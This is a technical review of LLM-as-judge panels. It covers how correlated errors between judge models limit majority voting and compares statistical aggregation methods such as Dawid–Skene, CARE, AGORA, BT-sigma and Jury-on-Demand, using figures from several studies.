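In 2024 GPT-4 was the usual choice of judge, but it was expensive. Verga and colleagues compared it with a panel of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere (their own employer), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge decided whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. Cohere's human annotators judged the same answers. The panel's majority vote agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, as measured by Cohen's kappa: 0.763 compared with 0.627 on Natural Questions, 0.906 with 0.841 on TriviaQA, and 0.867 with 0.830 on HotpotQA.

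The panel's ranking of nine chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. Its correlation with the Arena's ranking was 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's. But nine chatbots make only 36 pairs, and the reported values of Kendall's tau, 0.778 and 0.667, mean that the panel put 32 pairs in the Arena's order and GPT-4 put 30. The panel was clearly cheaper. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much.

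GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. A program that only checked whether the chatbot's answer contained the text of the reference answer reached a kappa of 0.651 on Natural Questions, slightly above GPT-4's 0.627. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the two answers, and a prompt that told it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The same prompt lowered the panel's kappa from 0.763 to 0.699, mostly because GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509. Whether GPT-4 or the panel agreed more with the human labels on that test set therefore depended on the prompt and the model it was written for.

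The panel's own members were harder to beat. Haiku alone reached 0.873 on HotpotQA, just above the panel. One member also did slightly better than the panel on each of two other sets, whose questions take several searches to answer. On one, Haiku scored 0.898 against the panel's 0.896, and on the other, Command R scored 0.886 against 0.871. But the best member changed from set to set. Averaged over all five sets, the panel's kappa was 0.861 and Haiku's was 0.853.

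The panel's errors also varied less from one chatbot to another. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for each chatbot with the accuracy calculated from human labels. The standard deviation of the differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, so the panel was less likely to distort a ranking of the chatbots.

Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBlender*, tested a panel of three open models on about 4,400 search results that people had graded for relevance on a four-point scale. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and each used a different prompt. The panel's kappa with the human grades was between 0.250 and 0.262 under five ways of combining the models' grades, compared with 0.245 for the best member. The gains are real but tiny, and agreement was poor for the panel and all its members.

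### Nine judges and 100 labels per item

Kohli's nine-judge study, cited in the discussion of theory for its average error correlation of 0.39, is a much harder test of panels. The judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3. On two test sets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two events.

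Each set had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, moderate and high disagreement among the labelers. In a fourth set, RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the right choices come from a fixed answer key.

| Test set | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
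|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, and the nine judges split evenly between the leading labels on 11 items there. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly changed this.

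Kohli obtained the predictions in the fourth column by simulation. Kohli first sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, then counted how often each judge gave each label at each level, for each right answer (entailment, neutral or contradiction). The simulation ran 10,000 times per item, each time drawing a label for every judge independently from these frequencies and taking the majority. The simulated judges therefore have the same accuracy as the real ones and make the same kinds of mistake at each level. The only difference is that, within a level, the simulated judges' mistakes are independent of one another.

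On MNLI, the simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when measured with three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten.

When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' outputs more random, the nine judges still counted as 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes on MNLI. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated. The effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Removing a single judge raised the majority's accuracy in six of the nine cases. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average member.

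### Shared errors and shared conventions

These results count a judge as wrong whenever its answer differs from the most common human label, which is a questionable standard for ambiguous sentences. Suppose 55 people say that "The choir rehearsed until nine" entails "The singers went home at nine", and 45 call the pair neutral. If all nine judges read the sentences strictly and answer "neutral", they have followed a reasonable convention, but the calculation counts nine identical errors.

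All nine judges missed the same 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 came from the third of the set on which people disagreed most, and five from the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. In about half of these errors, the judges answered "contradiction" where people preferred another label. That could be a shared mistake, but the results would look the same if the models applied a broader definition of contradiction than people do.

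Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, however. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. Their average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.39 on the full set.

Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and applied the same formula, which gave 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Because the draws were independent, only the items themselves could make the labels' errors coincide. Ambiguity alone therefore reduces ten human labels to between four and six effective votes. The models' lower figures reflect something else the models share, though part of the difference may be that individual people answer less predictably than models do.

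The RewardBench result uses an answer key, but answer keys contain mistakes too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces bad labels in such benchmarks to rules used to construct the items, errors copied from older datasets, and items with no stable best answer. Even a few bad labels can make independent judges look dependent. Suppose nine judges each err independently on 5% of items, and the key is wrong on another 2%, on which all nine disagree with it. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.28, and the formula would give 2.8 votes for nine fully independent judges. On a test where the panel is right more than 90% of the time, a low count is therefore weak evidence of dependence unless someone has checked the key.

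*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compares judges' predictions with the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Labelling conventions cannot affect these results. Judges that differed in either model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. Sixteen votes from the same model and prompt counted as only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

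Another objection is that Kohli's simulation measured difficulty by human disagreement, but some sentences may be easy for people and hard for all current models. The simulation would treat these as ordinary easy items and attribute the resulting shared errors to dependence between the judges. This makes no difference to a developer who uses the panel as it is, because the majority is wrong either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If the shared errors come from items too hard for today's models, improving the judges would help more than varying them.

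Newer models show the same pattern, and its cause is still unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with human labels on nine test sets. They also included Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts and writes no text. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels. For essays by learners of English, 36% of the labels were in the top two of five levels, but none of these judges put more than about 4% of the essays there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, but they could not rule out that the models share a tendency to avoid high marks. Nearly half of the essay labels were averages that fell exactly between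 two levels, so a rounding rule decided them.

### What 32 judges can recover

The 32-judge study by Li and colleagues used the same three kinds of sentence task with newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When each answer was scored as right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. By this measure, the panel was no better than Kohli's, which was less than a third of the size.

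The panel's count is somewhat higher when the panel is used to estimate how divided people are, but that count comes from a different comparison. For each label, Li and colleagues squared the difference between the share of judges and the share of the 100 people who chose it, then added up the squares. They then calculated how many randomly sampled people would miss the true shares by as much. The answer was 2.3 on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI, so four people would have estimated the division of opinion better than all 32 models. If further judges resembled the existing ones, adding any number of them would not raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

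Li and colleagues calculated a third number for the variety of the judges' departures from human opinion, and it was higher, at 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. Suppose people divide 60, 30 and 10 between three labels. A judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third make the same right-or-wrong error, but they depart from human opinion in different directions, and the third number includes that difference. Part of the increase comes from the formula, which uses the average squared correlation, because squaring makes moderate correlations small. On MNLI, squaring the correlations between the original right-or-wrong errors alone raises the count from 1.97 to 3.54. Variety also doesn't guarantee that errors cancel. Li and colleagues constructed a panel that had a higher variety score than another but estimated human opinion less accurately.

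Li and colleagues then looked for better small panels. They started with the five most accurate judges, tried every panel that differed from this one in one or two members, kept those whose majority vote was more accurate, and picked the most varied. They did the same for panels of seven, and repeated both searches on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the variety score rose by 25% to 56%.

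On SNLI, for example, the search removed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, which ranked first and fourth for accuracy. It added Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last. The majority's accuracy still rose by a quarter of a point, because the strong judges had mostly given the same labels.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose and tested these panels on the same items. They searched 3,645 panels of five and 6,475 of seven, so some would look better by luck, and a gain of 0.1 to 1.1 points is only one to eleven items in 1,000. A later check replaced six of the 32 models and used the full sentence sets, with about 1,500 items each. The variety score again rose, by 24% to 48%, but the gain in accuracy shrank to between 0.03 and 0.26 points, or at most about four items. It is safer to conclude that a dissimilar weaker judge can replace a redundant strong one with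 little or no loss of accuracy. Testing whether it adds any accuracy would require fresh items.

### Judges from different developers

Choosing judges from different companies, the usual way to seek independent errors, achieves less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44 on MNLI, as did the two from Meta, while judges from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel drawn from the nine judges. The family effect was larger on RewardBench, where correlations were about 0.11 higher within families than between them.

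Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge from each company. The restriction did not change the variety score on MNLI and raised it by about 0.1, from 4.5, on the other two datasets. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did.

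Using different models seems to reduce shared errors more than choosing those models from different families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured error correlations between answers to reasoning problems, a task related to judging but not the same. The correlations averaged 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family, and 0.47 for models from different families.

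Favouritism is a separate reason to mix model families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested preferred answers from their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. If all the judges on a panel are one company's models and that company's chatbot is among those being compared, every vote may be biased in its favour. Mixing families reduces this bias even when it does not reduce other errors the judges share.

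### What unanimity is worth

All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous labels are therefore more reliable, but much less so than they would be with independent judges, who would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items instead of 9.1%. A developer who had people review every item with a dissenting vote would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The reviewers would have to check two thirds of the set, and they would miss the 29 errors on unanimous items.

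Agreement can be a weaker signal of correctness in other settings. Ding (2026) measured correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was often confidently wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* kept only the A/B tests on which two different models were each unanimous over 16 votes. This left 21% of the tests, and kappa with the real results was still only 0.39.

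Unanimous judges may also share a standard that an expert would reject. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether a medical chatbot responded appropriately when it lacked information. On a sample of 50 responses, the stricter clinician approved 52% and each judge approved 14 to 32 percentage points more, so a vote among the judges could not have corrected the difference. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so the size of the judges' error depends on which clinician sets the standard.

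One judge's confidence offers little protection either. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors on graded scales about which Jev was most confident. The three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. However, human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated.

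### The average judge, the best judge and a human rater

Most of the disagreement between the favourable results from 2024 and the discouraging ones from 2026 comes from whether a panel is compared with the average judge or the best one. Kohli reconciles the results this way, saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, although they actually compared it with GPT-4 and also reported every member's score. The table shows accuracy for Kohli's panel and for the 32 judges of Li and colleagues.

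| Panel and test set | Average judge | Best judge | Majority of all | Majority of the five best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | not reported |
| 32 judges, MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| 32 judges, SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| 32 judges, AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% |

The full panel beat the average judge on all three sets, by 2.4 to 5.3 points. Compared with the best judge, it ranged from 3.4 points worse to 1.2 points better. A vote among the five most accurate judges (last column) beat the best judge on all three sets, by 0.3 to 1.6 points, when the same labels were used to pick both the five and the best judge. This complicates the claim that panels cannot beat their best member. Weak members therefore explain part of why large panels do poorly, and correlated errors explain why the gain is small even without weak members.

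Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median of several judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of their nine test sets. Some panels do outperform their best member. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models mark German law exams from 0 to 18 and measured agreement with expert marks using a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more. On 16 public-law scripts, the median mark of three large open models scored 0.881, compared with 0.790 for the best of the three. On 71 criminal-law scripts, the median raised agreement only from 0.453 to 0.467.

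A panel of smaller models gained more on criminal law, from 0.336 to 0.488, when Al Zubaer and colleagues used the lowest of its three marks. That rule works well if all the models mark too generously, so the gain may come from correcting a shared leniency rather than from the models' errors being independent. The researchers tried two rules, and each panel did better with a different one. GPT-5 alone scored higher than either panel in both subjects, at 0.911 and 0.599.

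Averages look better than individuals, so comparing a panel with a single person requires care. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) first compared the average of five AI judges with the average of three people, and one person with one colleague. By that comparison, the panel was closer to human opinion than a person was on all three of the paper's scoring guides. When the panel and a held-out person were both compared with the same two-person average, the person was closer on the subjective guides. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applied the same principle to software tasks, such as summarizing code, and grouped items by how much people agreed. The best published judges fell below the human baseline overall, and two methods that combine several models did not consistently improve results.

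Finding the best judge also takes labels, which is the strongest practical argument for a panel. The two most accurate judges in Kohli's MNLI test were 1.7 points apart. With an error correlation of about 0.4, it would take roughly 3,400 labelled items for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Picking the wrong one of those two would lose little accuracy, but picking a judge by its results on another task can lose a lot. Among the 32 judges Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source and one of the worst at judging whether it was complete. Developers without labels for their task cannot tell how much the choice of judge matters, and a panel at least avoids relying entirely on the wrong one. A few hundred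 labels would usually be enough to reveal a gap as large as the 6.5 points between the best judge and the panel on Kohli's SNLI set.

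## Statistical models of judges' separate scores

A panel that reports only its mean scores discards information about its judges. Suppose three judges score three answers out of ten:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Judge C | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Answer's mean | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The bottom row puts answer 3 last because of one low score from C. It doesn't show that A and B both scored answer 3 above answer 2, or that B always scored exactly two points lower than A.

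### Separating the answer from the judge

A simple model splits each score into three parts:

score = answer + judge + remainder

The answer part is the answer's mean. The judge part, or severity, is the judge's mean minus the overall mean: +1.33 for A and −0.67 for both B and C. The remainder is whatever is left. For example, A's score for answer 1 is 7 + 1.33 − 0.33 = 8. The remainders are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
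|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −0.33 | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Judge B | −0.33 | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Judge C | +0.67 | +1.33 | −2.00 |

A and B have identical remainders, so they differ only in severity. The largest remainder is C's on answer 3, where C disagrees with the other two. But the model gives B and C the same severity, which is misleading because B is strict on every answer and C on only one. On the first two answers, C averages half a point more than the mean of A and B, which suggests a score of 6.5 for answer 3. C's actual score is 4.5 points lower. The remainder is only −2.00 because the low score also pulled down C's mean and the answer's mean.

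Comparing each judge with the mean of the others avoids part of this problem. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that including a judge in the mean shrinks its measured deviation by a fifth when there are five judges. With three judges, the deviation shrinks by a third, so A is 2 points above the mean of B and C but only 1.33 points above the mean of the whole panel.

If every judge scores every answer, severity adds the same amount to each answer's mean and does not affect the ranking. It matters when judges score different answers. If only B scored answer 1 and only A scored answer 3, the scores would be 6 and 7, and the weaker answer would rank higher. Severity can also distort a median. The raw medians are 7, 6 and 5, but lowering A's scores by one point and raising B's by one changes them to 7, 5 and 6, which puts answer 3 second.

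A large remainder can mean that C misread answer 3, or that C was the only judge to notice an invented citation. Patterns over many items are more informative. A judge whose dissents cluster on one system's answers may be biased, but if all the judges split on the same items, those items may be ambiguous. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports the second pattern. Four judges reassessed 300 conversations for whether a chatbot had taken a side, and pairs of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of them. Most disagreements were over conversations on the border between neutral and a slight leaning.

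### Error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates when nobody knows the right verdicts. Each judge has a table of probabilities π(t, v), the chance of giving verdict v when the right verdict is t. If p(t) is how common verdict t is overall, the probability that t is right for a particular item is proportional to

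p(t) × π₁(t, v₁) × π₂(t, v₂) × … × πₖ(t, vₖ)

where v₁ to vₖ are the verdicts of the k judges. The method can start by treating the majority vote as a provisional answer key and marking every judge against it. The resulting tables give new probabilities for each item, which serve as a better key for marking the judges again. The two steps alternate until the numbers settle.

Suppose that half of all answers are good. Judge A passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, while B and C each pass 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. If A fails an answer and the other two pass it, a majority vote passes it. Under Dawid–Skene, the probability that an answer is good and gets these three verdicts is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.020, and the probability that it is bad and gets them is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.162. The answer is therefore 89% likely to be bad. The passes from B and C are weak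 evidence because both judges also pass most bad answers.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges err independently given the right verdict. If B and C pass bad answers for the same reason, the formula counts that reason twice. A shared bias can also distort the estimated error rates. If three of five judges favour long answers, their agreement shapes the provisional key, and the two unbiased judges then appear inaccurate.

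### Modelling what the judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, drop the independence assumption. They allow for confounders, hidden factors other than quality that affect several judges' scores at once. With one confounder, such as length, the idea is roughly

score = a × quality + b × confounder + remainder

where a and b differ from judge to judge. To estimate these weights without labels, CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. This matrix, Θ, describes how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are known. CARE then looks for two matrices such that

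Θ = S − L

S is mostly zeros and captures direct links between a few pairs of judges. L has low rank, so a small number of hidden factors can account for all of it. Those factors should be quality and the confounders.

The scores alone don't show which factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality, so it would pick length if length influenced the judges more than quality did. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that seems likely. The judges must also differ in how they respond to the factors. If every judge gave length and quality equal weight, their scores would reflect only the sum of the two, and no formula could separate them.

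Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small open models as judges on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, its average error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain mean. The paper's headline figure of 26.8% is a comparison with majority vote. On the six with two possible verdicts, the version designed for such data was 1 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the mean. On three of these six datasets, the version designed for numerical scores was less accurate than the mean, by nine points in one case.

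The hidden factors can also help a developer diagnose a panel. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. Zhao and colleagues caution that such correlations do not prove what caused a factor.

### Judges of unequal reliability

Dawid–Skene has a second weakness, which is that its tables are large. On a five-point scale each judge's table has 20 free probabilities, and a few hundred items leave little evidence for each. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, keeps the independence assumption but uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers per judge. The probability that a judge gives an answer at least k points is

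P(score ≥ k) = Λ(αq − βₖ)

where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), q is the answer's quality, α is the judge's reliability and βₖ is the judge's threshold for giving k points. Take an answer with q = 1 and two judges with α = 2. If the lenient judge's threshold for four points is 1 and the strict judge's is 3, they give at least four points 73% and 27% of the time. They are equally reliable and differ only in severity, like A and B in the first example. A judge with α near zero gives much the same scores to good and bad answers.

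AGORA estimates all these numbers from the scores alone. When it combines the scores, it gives each judge a weight roughly proportional to α², so a judge twice as reliable as another counts about four times as much, other things being equal. It also learns how criteria are related, so scores for a summary's coherence can improve the estimate of its relevance.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five models from a pool of ten and measured how well each method's scores matched the order of human ratings. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for random samples of 50 items and for the full sets.

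| Method | Summaries: 50 / all 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 / all 360 | Translation: 50 / all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| CARE | 0.518 / 0.559 | 0.701 / 0.709 | 0.436 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

AGORA did better than the mean for nearly every panel, but only by 0.005 to 0.027 on average. A much simpler rule is to drop the judge that agrees least with the others and average the rest. On summaries, this rule scored 0.538 and 0.562, achieving about three quarters of AGORA's improvement. On 50 translations, it scored 0.452, slightly more than AGORA.

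Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on every set of 50 items and better on every full set, as expected of a method that has large tables to estimate. CARE gained much less here than in its own tests, possibly because five judges are too few to separate hidden factors. The measures also differ. Zhao and colleagues measured distance from the human score, so correcting for severity could improve a method's result, whereas severity that is the same for every item has no effect on a rank correlation.

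Ahn also works out when weighting is worthwhile. Let δ be the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities divided by their average. In a simplified version of the model, when δ is small, the accuracy lost by using a plain mean is proportional to δ², and the number of items needed for weighting to beat the mean is proportional to 1/δ². Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of items required. In simulations with δ of 0.26 or more, AGORA beat the mean in at least 93% of trials with 25 items.

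For pairwise comparisons, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a similar method called BT-sigma. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden quality and predicts the winner from the difference. BT-sigma adds a number σ for each judge:

P(answer i beats answer j) = Λ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / σ)

If two answers differ in quality by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 88%, and a judge with σ = 2 does so with probability 62%. The method finds the values of each answer's quality and each judge's σ that best fit the probabilities the judges assign to their verdicts. Qian and colleagues note that the method works only with open models, because closed ones do not expose these probabilities.

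They tested BT-sigma with eight small judges on the same collection of summaries. The correlation with human rankings was 0.452 for averaged probabilities, 0.494 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 for BT-sigma. About four fifths of BT-sigma's gain over averaging therefore came from fitting one consistent ranking, and the rest from weighting the judges. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 with the ordinary model. On dialogue, the correlations averaged over four criteria were 0.546, 0.585 and 0.598 for the same three methods, in that order.

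The reliability that BT-sigma learns mainly measures consistency. A judge is inconsistent if, for example, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. On summaries, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and at 0.72 with the judge's agreement with people. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so it could look highly reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without labels the method cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

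In *MAPLE*, Jinji, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) have judges compare answers separately on several criteria. Their method estimates how much each criterion matters and how reliable each judge is. They report that it agrees more closely with human evaluations than the methods they compared it with.

### Learning which judge to trust on an item

A judge may be reliable on short answers and careless on long ones, which a single weight cannot represent. Jury-on-Demand, the method in *Who Judges the Judge?*, uses human labels to learn such differences. For each judge, task and criterion, it trains a classifier to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. The classifier sees features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic. For a new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliabilities, r, and computes

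score = Σ rᵢyᵢ / Σ rᵢ

where yᵢ is judge i's score. In the first example, suppose the predicted reliabilities on answer 3 are 0.8 for A and B and 0.4 for C. The weighted score is then (0.8 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) / 2 = 5.2, compared with a plain mean of 4.7. If the system selects only two judges, it leaves C out and the score is 6.

The tests of Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges item by item, used ten judges to score summaries and answers written from retrieved documents for groundedness, relevance and completeness. For the groundedness of answers, Jury-on-Demand's Kendall's tau with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the plain mean of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. A regression that used human labels to give each judge one fixed weight reached 0.65, so most of the gain over the mean on this task came from having labels rather than from choosing judges item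 by item. Choosing judges this way mattered more for completeness. On one dataset, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.54, the mean 0.38 and the fixed weights 0.36.

These gains are larger than AGORA's or BT-sigma's, but the method needs human scores for training and tuning. What it learned transferred only partly to new subject areas. The method also failed more often on long and complex answers. In the groundedness test, all the judges did worse on long answers, but some declined more than others. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B on short answers but fell well behind them on long ones, where the system selected it least often.

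### When most errors go one way

Some panels need a different voting rule more than they need different weights. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly from the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and then each model judged all the feedback. Most recognized over 96% of valid comments but under 25% of invalid ones.

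Judges can have high accuracy despite this problem because only about 7.5% of the comments that people checked were invalid. The judges' leniency also makes systems look more alike. People found 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge that passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would report 93.2% and 95.0%, reducing a gap of nearly nine points to less than two.

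Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote, which required eight of the 14 judges to call a comment valid. Its worst error in estimating a system's share of valid comments was 14.8 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Much of this error came from formatting. Almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the rule in effect counted them as votes against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the majority's worst error fell to 4.8 points.

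A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid, reduced the worst error to 2.8 points and was much less sensitive to missing verdicts. But it caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimates are close mainly because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel. Out of 100 comments, of which 7.5 are invalid, it wrongly rejects about 4.2 and wrongly accepts about 5.2, so it overstates the valid share by only one point. If half the comments were invalid and the veto's error rates stayed the same, it would overstate the valid share by 32 points. Choosing the threshold of four also required human labels. No threshold would catch every invalid comment, since more than a quarter of them were missed by all 14 judges.

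The study's other remedy estimates the error rates directly. If g is a system's true share of valid outputs, u the share of valid outputs that a judge passes and w the share of invalid outputs that it rejects, the judge's pass rate should be

P = gu + (1 − g)(1 − w)

With u = 0.96, w = 0.25 and a pass rate of 94.4%, g is 92.4%. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges and 14 systems at once, using human labels for some systems to fix the error rates. Without labels, the worst error was 15.8 points. With one labelled system the method matched the best veto, and with five its error on the remaining system averaged 1.2 points. That average is not directly comparable with the veto's worst case over six systems. However, with four or more labelled systems, the method's worst result was better than the best voting rule's.

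The labels took about 200 hours of work for five systems. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, which would not hold for a new system that makes subtler mistakes. The correction applies only to a system's overall score and does not identify which comments are invalid.

### Which panel decisions to check

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, leave the panel's verdict unchanged and estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Their method, SCUR, uses the probability that each judge assigns to one of two answers. Where possible, it also uses the judge's probabilities after a change of conditions, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter scoring guide. It models the log-odds as

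log-odds = aq + b + d + e + remainder

This model extends the split into answer, judge and remainder. Here *q* is the panel's shared preference on the item, *a* is how strongly the judge follows it, *b* is the judge's general lean, *d* is the effect of the conditions on the whole panel, and *e* is the judge's own additional reaction to those conditions.

From this model, SCUR derives three warning signs: the panel's overall preference is weak, individual judges are uncertain or differ from what the others' verdicts predict, or the probabilities depend heavily on the conditions. It converts each sign to a percentile, z, by comparing the item with other unlabelled items, and combines them:

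risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 give a risk of 0.79. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the answer that the human label marked as worse. The unanimous vote showed no sign of a problem, but the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to answer order, and the risk was 0.97.

Across five benchmarks, the half of the items that SCUR rated lowest in risk had an average error rate of 14.7%. The rate was 17.4% for the half on which the judges' mean probability was furthest from 50%. SCUR also did better than the simpler measures on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. Two of the five benchmarks had only 40 and 83 test items, so their results are imprecise. Because q is the panel's preference rather than the truth, a shared bias that persists through every change of conditions will not raise the risk. A developer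 can use the score to choose items for human review or for a more expensive judge.

### Can weighting overcome shared errors?

Kohli tested whether better aggregation could close the gap between the nine-judge panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. It was slightly worse on SNLI, no different on RewardBench and 0.8 points better on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere, even though the weights were calculated using the correct answers. A third method, which based the weights on error correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers it unstable and leaves it out of the conclusion that established methods close at most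 11% of the gap.

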